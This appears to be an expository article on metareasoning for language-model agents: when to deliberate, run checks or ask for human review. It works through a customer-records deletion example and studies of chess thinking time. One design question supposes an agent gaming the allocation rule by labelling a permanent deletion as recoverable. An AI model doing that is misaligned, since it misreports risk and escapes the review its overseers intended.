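# Deciding when an agent should think longer, check its work or be reviewed by a person

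## What is being decided and the terms needed to discuss it

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to do, and when to stop and act. Decision theorists and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, because no real agent has time to think everything through. Today the question arises mostly for programs that use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes these programs as working in a loop, in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, validates it and executes it.

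Each pass through the loop can end in a *step*, which is one action the agent takes in the world, such as running a command or sending a message. Before a step, the agent has five options. It can act now. It can deliberate longer, where *deliberation* is any computation the agent does before a step, such as reasoning, planning or comparing candidate actions. It can run a *check*, which is an automated test of the proposed step by a program or another model. It can ask a person, either through *escalation*, which hands over the whole decision, or through *human review*, in which a person inspects the proposed step and can stop or change it. Escalation may also go to a stronger model instead of a person. Finally, the agent can leave the step undone.

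An *allocation rule* sets how much deliberation, checking and human review each step gets. Designers who don't write one down still have an implicit rule, which is usually to treat every step the same.

### An example: duplicate customer records

A company asks an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer database. The agent reads the schema (the description of the database's tables and columns), writes a script to find duplicates, tests it on a copy, deletes rows in the live database and emails the affected customers. Mistakes at these steps have very different consequences. If the agent misreads the schema, the test will probably reveal the error, and the agent loses a few minutes. If it sends a wrong email, nobody can take it back once a customer has read it. A wrong deletion in the live database falls between these two in seriousness, and is worse if there is no backup.

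The calculations from here on use the deletions, and each deletion counts as a step. A correct deletion is worth $10. A wrong deletion removes a record that only looked like a duplicate, such as that of a son who shares his father's name and address. It costs $1,000 if it is permanent and $20 if someone can restore the row. Each deletion has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Leaving a row alone has a value of $0.

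*Stakes* are the difference in outcome between getting a step right and getting it wrong, including the cost of repair. For a permanent deletion they come to $1,010, the $10 forgone plus the $1,000 lost; for a recoverable one they come to $30. *Uncertainty* is the agent's lack of knowledge about which outcome will follow, and probabilities express it. Expected utility combines the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

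EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good it is. For a permanent deletion the sum is 0.995 × $10 − 0.005 × $1,000 = $4.95.

| | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Value if correct | $10 | $10 |
| Value if wrong | −$1,000 | −$20 |
| Chance of being wrong | 0.5% | 0.5% |
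| Stakes | $1,010 | $30 |
| Expected utility of deleting | $4.95 | $9.85 |
| Expected utility of leaving the row alone | $0 | $0 |

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987; put online in 2013) gives the usual reason for ranking acts this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices satisfy the axioms of utility theory behaves as if it assigned utilities to outcomes and maximized their expected value. Using dollars as the utilities is a further assumption, which is reasonable when the sums are small relative to the company's resources but fails for a firm that could go out of business if it lost one customer.

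If the agent could only delete a row or leave it alone, it should delete whether the deletion is permanent or recoverable. The chance of error is the same in both cases, but wrong deletions reduce the average value of a permanent deletion by $5.00 and that of a recoverable one by only 10 cents. A check that cost 50 cents a row might therefore be worth buying for permanent deletions, but it would not be for recoverable ones, however accurate it was.

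### Why equal treatment wastes effort

The 0.5% is an average, and the chance of error can differ between rows. Suppose there are 1,000 rows to delete permanently. In 900 of them, the two records agree on name, address, email and date of birth, and the chance of error is 0.1%. In the other 100, only name and address agree, and the chance is 4.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but deleting has an expected utility of $8.99 for each row in the first group and minus $31.41 for each row in the second.

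Deleting all 1,000 rows without checking any is worth $4,950 in expectation, with five wrong deletions. Suppose the company can carefully check 100 rows, and assume, generously, that a careful check never misses a wrong deletion. Checking every tenth row would prevent half a wrong deletion on average and save $500. Using the same 100 checks on the doubtful rows would prevent 4.1 and save $4,100. Dividing the effort into a brief glance at each of the 1,000 rows could do worse than either, because a reviewer who glanced only at the name and address could make the same mistakes as the script.

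The comparison should also include the option of leaving some steps undone. If the agent skips the 100 doubtful rows and deletes the rest, the expected total rises from $4,950 to $8,091 without anyone reviewing the rows.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) observe in *Selecting Computations* that classical game-playing programs explore possible sequences of moves in a fixed order, up to a depth limit. Following an unpromising or highly predictable line to great depth is often wasted work. The same amount of exploration produces better moves when the program directs it to lines whose outcomes help it choose. Xu similarly notes that language-model agents can become more reliable without retraining if they generate and compare several answers or search through a tree of possible plans, but that using these methods everywhere adds cost and delay.

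Even when the stakes are high and there is a real chance of error, more effort is justified only if it could change what the agent does. If nothing in the database distinguishes the father from the son, another hour of reasoning over the same fields won't help the agent tell them apart, whereas a one-minute phone call to the household would.

### Choosing an action and choosing a computation

Before every step, an agent chooses what to do in the world, such as whether to delete a row, and what to compute first, if anything. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes externally directed actions, such as opening a door, from internally directed ones, such as writing data to a memory location. It uses the term "computations" for internal actions that may help the agent choose better external ones. Both kinds of action can use the same time and energy, so the agent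 has to weigh them against each other.

Hay and colleagues call the choice of action the object-level problem and the choice of computation the metalevel problem. In their version of the metalevel problem, the agent may at any moment run one of the available computations or stop. Each computation lowers the agent's total reward by a fixed amount and returns a result that changes its estimates of how good each action is. When the agent stops, it takes the action with the highest estimate. A computation can make up for the lost reward only by leading to a better action.

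They also explain why the metalevel problem differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about them by playing. Every trial in a bandit problem is a real play with real consequences, whereas a simulated trial usually uses the same resources whether the simulated action is good or terrible. For example, running the deletion script on a copy of the database takes the same few minutes whether the script is sound or would wipe the whole table. Running it on the live database to see what happens is like a bandit trial, because any damage would be real. Bandit methods are also designed for endless sequences of plays, so they include no point at which to stop deliberating and act.

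In practice, distinguishing a step from a check takes some judgement. The test on the copy is a command, and so a step, but it functions as a check for the decision about the upcoming deletions because its purpose is to provide information about them.

Thinking longer can make an answer less useful even when computing power is free, because the situation changes while the agent thinks. Horvitz describes a patient in intensive care whose breathing is changing quickly. An automated system must estimate the probability of a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It makes the estimate by repeated random simulation, which becomes more precise the longer it runs, but the patient is short of breath in the meantime. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The resulting value rises to a peak and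 then falls, because after that point the loss from delay outweighs the gain in precision.

If the patient then shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, the discount for delay steepens, and a cruder procedure that refines its estimate quickly at first and slowly later now works better than the simulation. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the trade-off and did not base them on measurements. They show that the best stopping point can come before the full answer, but not how long any actual system should compute. Delay matters much less for the customer records, because duplicates that have been in a database for years can wait until a reviewer is back on Monday.

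Perfect rationality requires an agent to maximize expected utility at every instant, which ignores the time needed to compute the best choice. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* concludes that, for this reason, no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually return what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. A third standard requires the agent to choose the best combination of computations and action for each decision. This is closer to what is wanted, but finding that combination also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

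### How the idea developed

The idea of valuing a computation grew out of work on valuing information. In Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966, the value of a piece of information is how much it can be expected to improve a decision. In 1968, according to the history Hay and colleagues give, James Matheson noted that computations could be chosen the same way, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Good (1971), in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, a half-joking letter to a statistics journal, defined "Type II rationality" as the recommendation "to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing", and referred readers to his 1962 article on how rational a manager should be. Horvitz brought the idea to medical decision systems in 1987. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a later paper from the same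 line of work, defined the expected value of computation and used it to control how much effort a system puts into a problem before acting or turning to another one.

Between 1988 and 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the theory into working programs. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. Their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. The same question now arises for language-model agents, whose mistakes can do more harm than losing a game. Xu describes the current view of such an agent as a "risk-aware, budgeted controller", with limits on its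 time, its tool calls and the side effects it may cause. Read-only queries may run with minimal deliberation, while irreversible writes, deployments and payments trigger further verification or human confirmation. This is a coarse allocation rule, because it would give all 1,000 permanent deletions the same extra scrutiny, including the 900 that hardly need it.

### The decisions in the order a designer meets them

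A better rule takes a series of decisions, and most of them depend on the ones before.

1. What is one more computation or check worth on a given step, after subtracting its cost?
2. Which simpler rule should the agent follow when that calculation itself costs too much? The search for the best program that a given machine can run goes by the name of bounded optimality.
3. Where do the inputs come from? The $1,000 and the 0.5% were given above, but a designer has to estimate them, and the estimates may be poor.
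4. How should the agent divide its reasoning and automated checks among the schema, the script, the deletions and the emails?
5. When should the agent act on its own, and when should it ask a person?
6. Which steps should reviewers see if the agent proposes more than they can read, given that reviewers also miss some of the bad ones?
7. How can the designer keep people, or the agent itself, from gaming the rule, for example by labelling a permanent deletion as recoverable?
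8. Does the finished rule lead to better outcomes than spending the same effort evenly?

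## Working out what one more computation or check is worth

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* describes a chess player in a tournament who leans towards a pawn move but is unsure. The player could examine the pawn move further, look at the bishop move that seems second best, search the board for something new, or play the pawn move and save time on the clock. The value of further thought depends on how much it is likely to improve the player's choice of move.

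### The formula

An agent that must act at once takes the action with the highest expected utility, max_a EU(a), where a runs over the available actions. If it runs a computation c first and gets a result r, it revises its estimates and takes whichever action then looks best, which is worth max_a EU(a | r). The agent cannot know r in advance, so it averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability P(r). The *value of computation* is that average, minus the value of acting at once, minus the cost of the computation:

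VOC(c) = Σ_r P(r) × max_a EU(a | r) − max_a EU(a) − cost(c)

For each possible result, the agent finds the action that would then look best, and only afterwards averages the values of those actions. The order matters because the agent chooses after seeing the result, so it can take an action if the result is favourable and drop it if not. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, explain this through an apparent paradox, which is that computing can help even though the estimate for any single action, averaged over all possible results, stays the same. (MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search, a way of planning by simulating possible futures at random.) The average value from choosing after each result is always at least as high as the value of the best action chosen in advance. The two are equal when one action stays best whatever the result, and the computation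 then uses resources without improving the choice.

### A check on the customer records

A check is a computation with two possible results, a pass and a flag. Suppose the company with the duplicate customer records can buy one for its deletions. The *catch rate* of a check or reviewer is the share of bad steps it stops, here 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good steps it flags or stops, here 5%.

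Of every 1,000 deletions, 5 are wrong and 995 are right. On average, the check flags 4.5 of the wrong ones and 49.75 of the right ones, or 54.25 in all. The chance that a flagged deletion is wrong is therefore 4.5 / 54.25, or about 8.3%, up from 0.5% before the check. If a deletion passes the check, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.05%.

If a deletion is permanent and a flagged row carries an 8.3% chance of losing $1,000, deleting that row has an expected utility of minus $73.78. The agent should leave it alone, even though more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Deleting a row only if it passes the check is worth an average of $8.95 per row checked, compared with $4.95 for deleting without a check, so the check is worth about $4.00 per row before its own cost. Counting errors over 1,000 rows gives the same figure, because the check saves $4,500 by preventing 4.5 wrong deletions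 and forgoes about $498 by blocking 49.75 correct ones, for a net gain of about $4,000.

When someone can restore the row for $20, deleting it after a flag is still worth $7.51, while leaving it alone is worth $0. The agent should delete the row whether the check flags it or passes it, so the same check is worth nothing. A company that obeyed the flags anyway would lose about 41 cents a row, because it would give up 50 cents of useful deletions to avoid 9 cents of damage.

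| | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting without a check | $4.95 | $9.85 |
| Deleting after a pass | $9.47 | $9.98 |
| Deleting after a flag | −$73.78 | $7.51 |
| Best choice after a flag | Leave the row | Delete |
| Average value with the check | $8.95 | $9.85 |
| Value of the check before its cost | $4.00 | $0 |

The two columns differ because the agent should accept a higher chance of error when a deletion is recoverable. Deleting is better than leaving the row alone as long as the chance of error is below $10 / $1,010, or about 1%, for a permanent deletion, and below $10 / $30, or about 33%, for a recoverable one. A flag raises the chance of error to 8.3%, so the agent should then leave the row alone if the deletion would be permanent, but still delete it if the deletion would be recoverable.

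*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* uses a threshold of this kind for an intensive-care patient much like the one in Horvitz's example. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Ventilating her unnecessarily could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia, while untreated respiratory failure could stop her heart. The utilities of these outcomes determine a probability of respiratory failure, p*, above which the doctors should ventilate her. More computing can make the program's estimate of that probability more precise, but it improves the advice only if it might move the estimate across p*.

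### When a computation is worth nothing

An agent can be completely uncertain about a question and still have no reason to investigate it. Suppose it has to delete one of two customer records that are identical in every field. It may have no idea which one a clerk entered first, but it does not need to know, because deleting either has the same effect.

Game-playing programs can save a great deal of work by skipping computations that cannot change their choice of move. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990; put online in 2013), calls a position in the search tree irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best. Suppose a rival move leads to several replies, and the opponent already has one that makes the move worse than the current favourite. Studying the other replies cannot make the rival move look better than the favourite, because the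 opponent can still choose the reply already found. The program skips such positions. Among the rest, it repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected net benefit, and it moves once no computation has a positive one.

Russell tested the program at Othello against alpha-beta search, again with the same evaluation function on both sides. It won six games to two against alpha-beta looking six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions to alpha-beta's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to compare playing strength closely, but a sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance.

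### Perfect information as a ceiling

The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. If the company knew which permanent deletions were wrong, it would make only the right ones and earn 0.995 × $10 = $9.95 a row. Acting unchecked earns $4.95, so perfect information is worth $5.00 a row. For recoverable deletions it is worth only 10 cents. No check can be worth more than perfect information, so a designer can rule out any check that costs more than that before finding out how accurate it is.

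The most that further deliberation can be worth is often less than the value of perfect information. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines the expected value of perfect computation as the gain from instantly having the probability the program would reach if it had time to finish its calculation. That probability may still leave considerable uncertainty. For the father and son with the same name and address, perfect information could prevent a $1,000 mistake, but perfect computation on the database is worth nothing.

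The ceiling, and the value of the check, also depend on what the agent would do otherwise. The $4.00 assumes that the agent knows only the average error rate. But 900 of the 1,000 rows are clear matches, and the other 100, which agree only on name and address, are doubtful. If the agent uses this fact and the check works equally well in both groups, the figures change:

| | 900 clear rows | 100 doubtful rows |
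|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Best choice without a check | Delete | Leave the row |
| Value of that choice | $8.99 | $0 |
| Value of deleting only on a pass | $9.39 | $5.01 |
| Value of the check before its cost | $0.40 | $5.01 |

The check is useful for the doubtful rows because the agent would otherwise leave them alone, and a pass makes it safe enough to delete them. Averaged over all 1,000 rows, the check is now worth 86 cents, down from $4.00, because sorting the rows by how many fields agree has already prevented most of the damage at no cost.

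If the check costs $1 a row, the company gets $7,952 by checking every row, $8,091 by skipping the doubtful rows and checking nothing, and $8,492 by checking only the doubtful rows. A designer who looked only at the average error rate would see a $4.00 benefit for a $1 price and check every row.

### A sequence of computations

An agent can run another check after seeing the result of the first, so it needs a plan that covers every result it might see. Hay and colleagues express their metalevel problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. Here a state is the list of results so far, and the agent's beliefs given those results determine the probability of each possible next result. Running a computation carries a penalty c, expressed as a reward of −c, and stopping earns the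 expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

The value of a plan is the expected utility of the action the agent finally takes, minus c times the expected value of N, the number of computations it runs.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement from running it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for everything the agent runs. In the paper's example, an emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city as a tornado approaches. One simulation may be unable to show that staying is safe enough, but two or three could.

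The same thing happens with the records. Suppose the company can buy several checks at $1 each, all with the rates given above and with independent errors. If the first check flags a permanent deletion, the agent leaves the row alone by default. A second check on its own is worth only 42 cents, less than its price, because even a pass would bring the chance of error down only to 0.94%, barely under the threshold for deleting. But the agent could buy the second check, buy a third if the second passes, and delete only if both pass. That plan is worth $5.57 after all costs. An agent using a myopic rule, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting, would stop at the flag and forgo that gain.

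The example depends on the errors being independent. Running the same program again on the same fields would return the same flag, and a second program that compares the same fields could make many of the same mistakes.

### How much computing can be worthwhile

Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The proof takes two steps. The best plan must do at least as well as acting at once, so the expected improvement in the agent's final choice must cover the expected cost of computing. That improvement cannot exceed the gain from knowing the truth. Together these give

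c × E[N] ≤ value of perfect information

For permanent deletions the limit is $5.00 / $1, or an average of five checks per row. For recoverable deletions it is a tenth of a check. Any plan that starts with a check exceeds that limit, so the best plan for recoverable deletions is to run none. The limit can be far above the number of checks an agent should run. Running one check for each permanent deletion, and more after a flag as described above, averages about 1.1 checks per row.

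The limit applies to the average, and Hay and colleagues show with an example that a single run can exceed it. An agent chooses between two actions. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. It can simulate the second action as often as it likes, with a small penalty each time. The best plan depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. With a suitable penalty, the best plan is to continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1, and to stop when it reaches 2 or −2.

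Two simulations starting from a difference of 0 give one success and one failure with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. (The paper prints 1/3, which does not match its set-up.) The agent is then back at 0 with the same information as at the start. If simulating was the right choice then, it still is, and this can happen any number of times.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each simulation costs 0.005. Perfect information is worth 1/12, or about 0.083, so the plan should average at most 16.7 simulations. It averages 3.6, but about 3 runs in 10,000 are still undecided after 20 simulations. By then the agent has spent 0.1, more than it could have gained by knowing the truth from the start. The value of perfect information limits what an agent should spend on average, but a single run can exceed that limit because the money already spent gives no reason to stop.

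Other problems have a firm limit on the number of simulations in any run. Suppose the first action's success rate is known and the second's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues show that the best plan then never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the reward. If c is 0.005, the limit is 47. The limit exists because each new result moves the estimated rate less than the one before, until another simulation can't be worth running.

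### Why bandit methods answer a different question

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* defines regret as the reward an agent misses by not taking the best action. The slot-machine player in a bandit problem misses reward with each poor choice made while learning, so bandit methods aim to keep total regret over all trials low. An agent that simulates first and acts once misses no reward during the simulations, so only the regret of its final action matters.

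A bandit method avoids options that look poor because trying them loses reward. In a simulation, a poor-looking option can be the most useful one to examine if there is a fair chance that it is the best. Hay and colleagues compared UCB1, a common bandit rule that gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried, with rules that estimate the value of information. With 25 options and a fixed number of simulations, UCB1 always did considerably worse.

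They also added a value-of-information rule to a program that plays Go on a small board. The rule chose which immediate moves to simulate, and a bandit method handled the rest of the search. When no simulation seemed worth the computation, the program moved at once and saved its unused simulations for later moves. This program won up to 64% of games against a version that used the bandit method throughout. Part of that advantage came from saving simulations, so the result does not show how much choosing them better helped.

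Choosing computations also differs from the standard bandit problem, in which a player can give each machine a score based only on its own record and always play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists for computations. In their example, whether to examine option A or option B first depends on the known value of a third option. A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. If the third option is worth 0, examining B is pointless, because B is the best choice on average even if it turns out to be worth 0.25. Examining A raises the expected outcome by 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, examining A still raises the expected outcome by 0.25, but examining B raises it by 0.375, so the agent should examine B first.

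### What the formula assumes

The calculations above treat the utilities as known, but rough estimates are often enough. With the other figures unchanged and only the average error rate to go on, the check is worth its $1 cost if a permanent wrong deletion does more than about $333 of damage. A company that is unsure whether the damage is $700 or $1,500 can justify the check without a better estimate, since both figures are above $333. A company that puts the damage between $100 and $600 would need to narrow its estimate first, because the threshold falls within that range.

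The formula also needs a model of what the computation will reveal, which is harder to supply. For the check, this means its catch rate and false-alarm rate. For a permanent deletion, each ten percentage points of catch rate are worth 50 cents, so if a check catches 50% of errors instead of the expected 90%, it is worth $2.00 a row instead of $4.00. If it catches only 5% of wrong deletions, the same as its false-alarm rate, a flag provides no information and the check is worthless. A test that repeats the script's own comparison of names and addresses could be nearly this uninformative about the errors that matter most. For open-ended reasoning there may be no rates to look up, and a language-model agent has to learn from experience how much thinking longer tends to help.

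Subtracting the cost of computation as a separate term assumes that it does not depend on the action or the state of the world. Hay and colleagues describe their fixed cost per computation as a simplification. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* starts from a more general formula, in which utility depends jointly on the outcome and the resources used, and subtracts a separate cost only where the two can be split. They cannot be split in the ventilator example, because delay harms the patient if she is in respiratory failure but, in the paper's model, does no harm if she is not. The harm from delay therefore depends on the fact the program is meant to determine, and the threshold p* changes while the program computes.

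The loss from delay may also be impossible to count separately when the agent has an opponent. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models games such as chess with clocks, where both players can prepare while one of them thinks but only the thinker's clock runs down. Thinking longer may reveal an attack, but it also gives the opponent time to find the defence, so a player who keeps thinking can miss a period when the attack is available and the defence is not. An agent tracking an intruder through a computer network could face the same problem, though an agent finding duplicate records would not, because it has no opponent.

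Finally, the formula covers a single decision, but a computation may also help with later ones. Many Go programs keep simulations from one move and use them in the next, and Hay and colleagues note that accounting for this would require a substantial extension of the theory. People also learn from thinking. In *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, Schut, Russek and colleagues found that players who spend more time thinking improve more, a benefit that a calculation for a single move would leave out.

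The chance to compute later can also change what an agent should do now. A step that leaves more room for later checks can be better even if it looks no better today. Sezener and Dayan imagine two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. The amounts are unknown but come from the same distribution, and a visitor chooses a room and then keeps the money from one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor must choose a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside the boxes before choosing one. For example, if each box is equally likely to hold $0 or $100, a visitor who can look will get $75 on average in the first room and about $97 in the second.

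### Whether people's thinking time follows this value

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 while evaluating 200 million positions a second. Callaway and colleagues put Kasparov's rate at about three a second. A player that slow has to choose what to think about and when, so chess is a good setting for testing whether people think longer when the extra thought is worth more.

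Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied 12.49 million games from the website Lichess, containing 519 million moves. The games came from 11 time settings, which differ in how much time players start with and how much they gain after each move. The researchers left out the first 14 turns, counting both players' moves, because players often know their openings by heart. They also left out all turns after the 75th.

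The researchers measured the benefit of thinking with the chess program Stockfish. They used a search one move deep to represent a choice made without thought. They treated the evaluations from a search 15 moves deep, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, as correct. After converting Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning, they defined the benefit of computation in a position as the difference in winning chances between the best move and the move the shallow search ranked first. In one example, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, and the deeper search shows that this allows a forced checkmate. In another position, both searches choose the same move, so the benefit is zero.

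In all 11 time settings, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games with 60 seconds per player and by 6.7 seconds in games with 600 seconds per player, or about 1% of the starting time in both cases. The link between benefit and thinking time was stronger among better players, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The link also held when they replaced the shallow search with a model trained to imitate weaker players' moves.

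This measure assumes that players know what they would find by thinking longer. Russek and colleagues therefore built a second measure, closer to the formula above. It treats the true value of each candidate move as uncertain, with a spread around the shallow estimate, and averages the benefit over the possible outcomes. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It also predicted longer thinking in some positions where the actual benefit was zero, such as those where several moves look close and the first choice happens to be right, because players can't know in advance that thinking won't help. The second measure still uses some hindsight, since it sets the spread for each move by how far the deep search differs from the shallow one.

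Russek and colleagues used the games to calculate how often players won from a given position with a given amount of time left, and how much that win rate fell as the clock ran down. This loss grew more than proportionally with the time spent, and it was larger when less time remained. Given such a loss, thinking time should increase with the benefit of thinking but level off, and players with more time should think longer. Players' average thinking times followed both patterns, although the calculation of the loss did not use how long players thought.

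Other explanations could produce part of this pattern. People take longer over choices that are harder or have more options, and response times in many tasks level off as difficulty increases. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compared how long strong Lichess players thought in fast games with the gap in Stockfish's evaluation between competing moves. Players thought longest when the gap was around a tenth of a pawn. Moves that close are hard to tell apart, but choosing the worse one usually does little harm. A player who knew the gap would often do better to pick either move and save the time, but one who doesn't know it may reasonably keep looking in case one of the moves is a blunder. Players may therefore be responding to the difficulty of the choice or to the expected benefit of more thought.

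Within a single game, players followed the calculated trade-off less closely. By that calculation, they should move faster as their clocks run down, but their slowest moves came when a middling amount of time was left. They also moved at different speeds in different time settings even when the time left, the position and the benefit of thinking were the same, although the setting should then make no difference. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may remember how long to usually spend on a kind of position in each setting and reuse that, which would take much less effort than working out the trade-off at every move.

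## Choosing a rule when the calculation itself costs too much

An agent can use the value-of-computation formula to decide whether another check is worth running, but applying the formula also takes computation. Suppose an agent can run several different checks on a customer record, each at most once. Each check is unused, passed or flagged, so two checks give 3² = 9 possible situations, ten give 59,049, and forty give about 10¹⁹. A computer that examined a billion situations a second would need nearly 400 years to plan for forty checks.

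The agent therefore has to limit the effort it puts into deciding how long to think. Choosing that limit well takes thought, which also needs a limit, and so on without end. This is the regress problem. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study of language-model agents, concludes that deciding what work is worth doing "becomes work in its own right" as runs grow longer. At some point the agent has to follow a rule without first calculating whether it is worth following.

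### How hard the exact calculation is

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan while they act, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment the rover can either act on its current plan or spend the moment improving it. Lin and colleagues proved that if running the planner to the end takes n units of time, finding the best policy for when to plan takes at most polynomial time in n, such as n² or n³.

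They call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", even though polynomial growth is usually considered manageable. Deciding when to plan would take appreciably more computation than planning, so the rover would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, and the regress would begin. Their proof also works by running the planner to the end and recording every state it passes through. A rover that did this would have a finished plan before it had decided whether planning was worthwhile. The proof also assumes that the rover knows in advance how each instruction will change the planner's state. Without that knowledge, the rover would have to learn by trial and error how its planning tends to progress.

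Even an agent that knew what its thinking would achieve could find it hard to divide its time. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it does best to spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. The extra hour changes the whole allocation, so the company cannot build a good allocation by adding one hour at a time.

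Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. They add that they proved only a weak form of hardness, so workable methods may exist when the number of time steps is moderate. The problem becomes easy if each further hour saves no more than the hour before.

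### A fixed budget

The rule that takes the least computation gives every decision the same amount of thought. The agent never has to calculate how long to think, but the rule works well only if the decisions are alike and the designer knows how much thought they need.

Lin and colleagues tested fixed thinking budgets in a simulated world where an agent crosses a windy 100-by-100 grid. Large budgets did best when the penalty for thinking was low or the penalty for moving was high, and small budgets did best when the penalties were reversed. An agent with a fixed budget could not tell which case it was in. Thinking as much as possible can be much worse than using a crude stopping rule. When Callaway and colleagues had an agent choose between two to five options, always running the maximum number of simulations earned 0.20 after subtracting the penalty for computation, while the optimal policy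 earned 0.66.

### The myopic rule

The myopic rule treats each computation as the last one before acting. It is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. An agent using the rule stops too early when several computations improve the decision only in combination.

Suppose two duplicate customer records have different phone numbers, and the agent must keep one number. Keeping the right number is worth $10 and keeping the wrong one is worth nothing. The agent can ask a model which number is current. Each answer counts as a vote and is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. After one vote, the agent has a 70% chance of being right. A second vote can confirm the first or produce a tie. The agent has no reason to switch in either case, so the second vote on its own is worth $0.

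Two more votes can overturn the first. If the agent buys a second vote, and a third only when the first two disagree, its chance of being right rises to 78.4%. The increase is worth 84 cents and takes 1.42 extra votes on average. At 25 cents a vote, the agent gains about 48 cents after costs. An agent using the myopic rule stops after the first vote, so it misses this gain.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule calls for another computation, the optimal policy continues too. This is because, if running one computation and then acting is better than acting now, the optimal policy can do at least that well by continuing. But the myopic rule can stop too early. Its decision to stop is certain to be right only if it would also stop in every situation the agent could reach by computing further.

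The rule can also choose the wrong first computation. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot at the edge of a gap, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, walking away is worth 0, and a wrong attempt destroys the robot. The robot can test whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound, and whether it can walk around the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. With time for two, it should drop the object first, even though that test can't identify the gap alone, and use the result to choose the second. This raises the expected value from 1/3 to 5/12.

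Lin and colleagues' agent estimated the benefit of one more round of planning from the improvement in the last round. They found that it performed poorly when it estimated several rounds ahead, because it based predictions on other predictions and the errors accumulated. The one-round version did better, and in the basic windy grid it beat the best fixed budget at every setting of the costs.

The myopic agent did worse in a grid where the wind carried it away from its goal while it was thinking. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was close to optimal there. The myopic agent sometimes drifted into unfamiliar squares, stopped to think again because it had no record of how planning had gone in them, and drifted further.

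### Priority scores and the blinkered rule

Giving each computation a fixed priority score might save effort, but it can't account for cases like the earlier example from Hay and colleagues, where the known value of a third option determined whether to examine A or B first. The table shows how much the agent can lose in that example by using a fixed score, if each examination reduces its payoff by 0.2, as in the paper. Each entry is the net gain over acting at once, assuming the agent continues optimally after its first examination.

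| | Third option worth 0 | Third option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine A first | 0.05 | 0.1375 |
| Examine B first | 0.0125 | 0.20 |

A score that always ranks A above B loses 0.0625 when the third option is worth 1, and one that always ranks B above A loses 0.0375 when the third option is worth 0.

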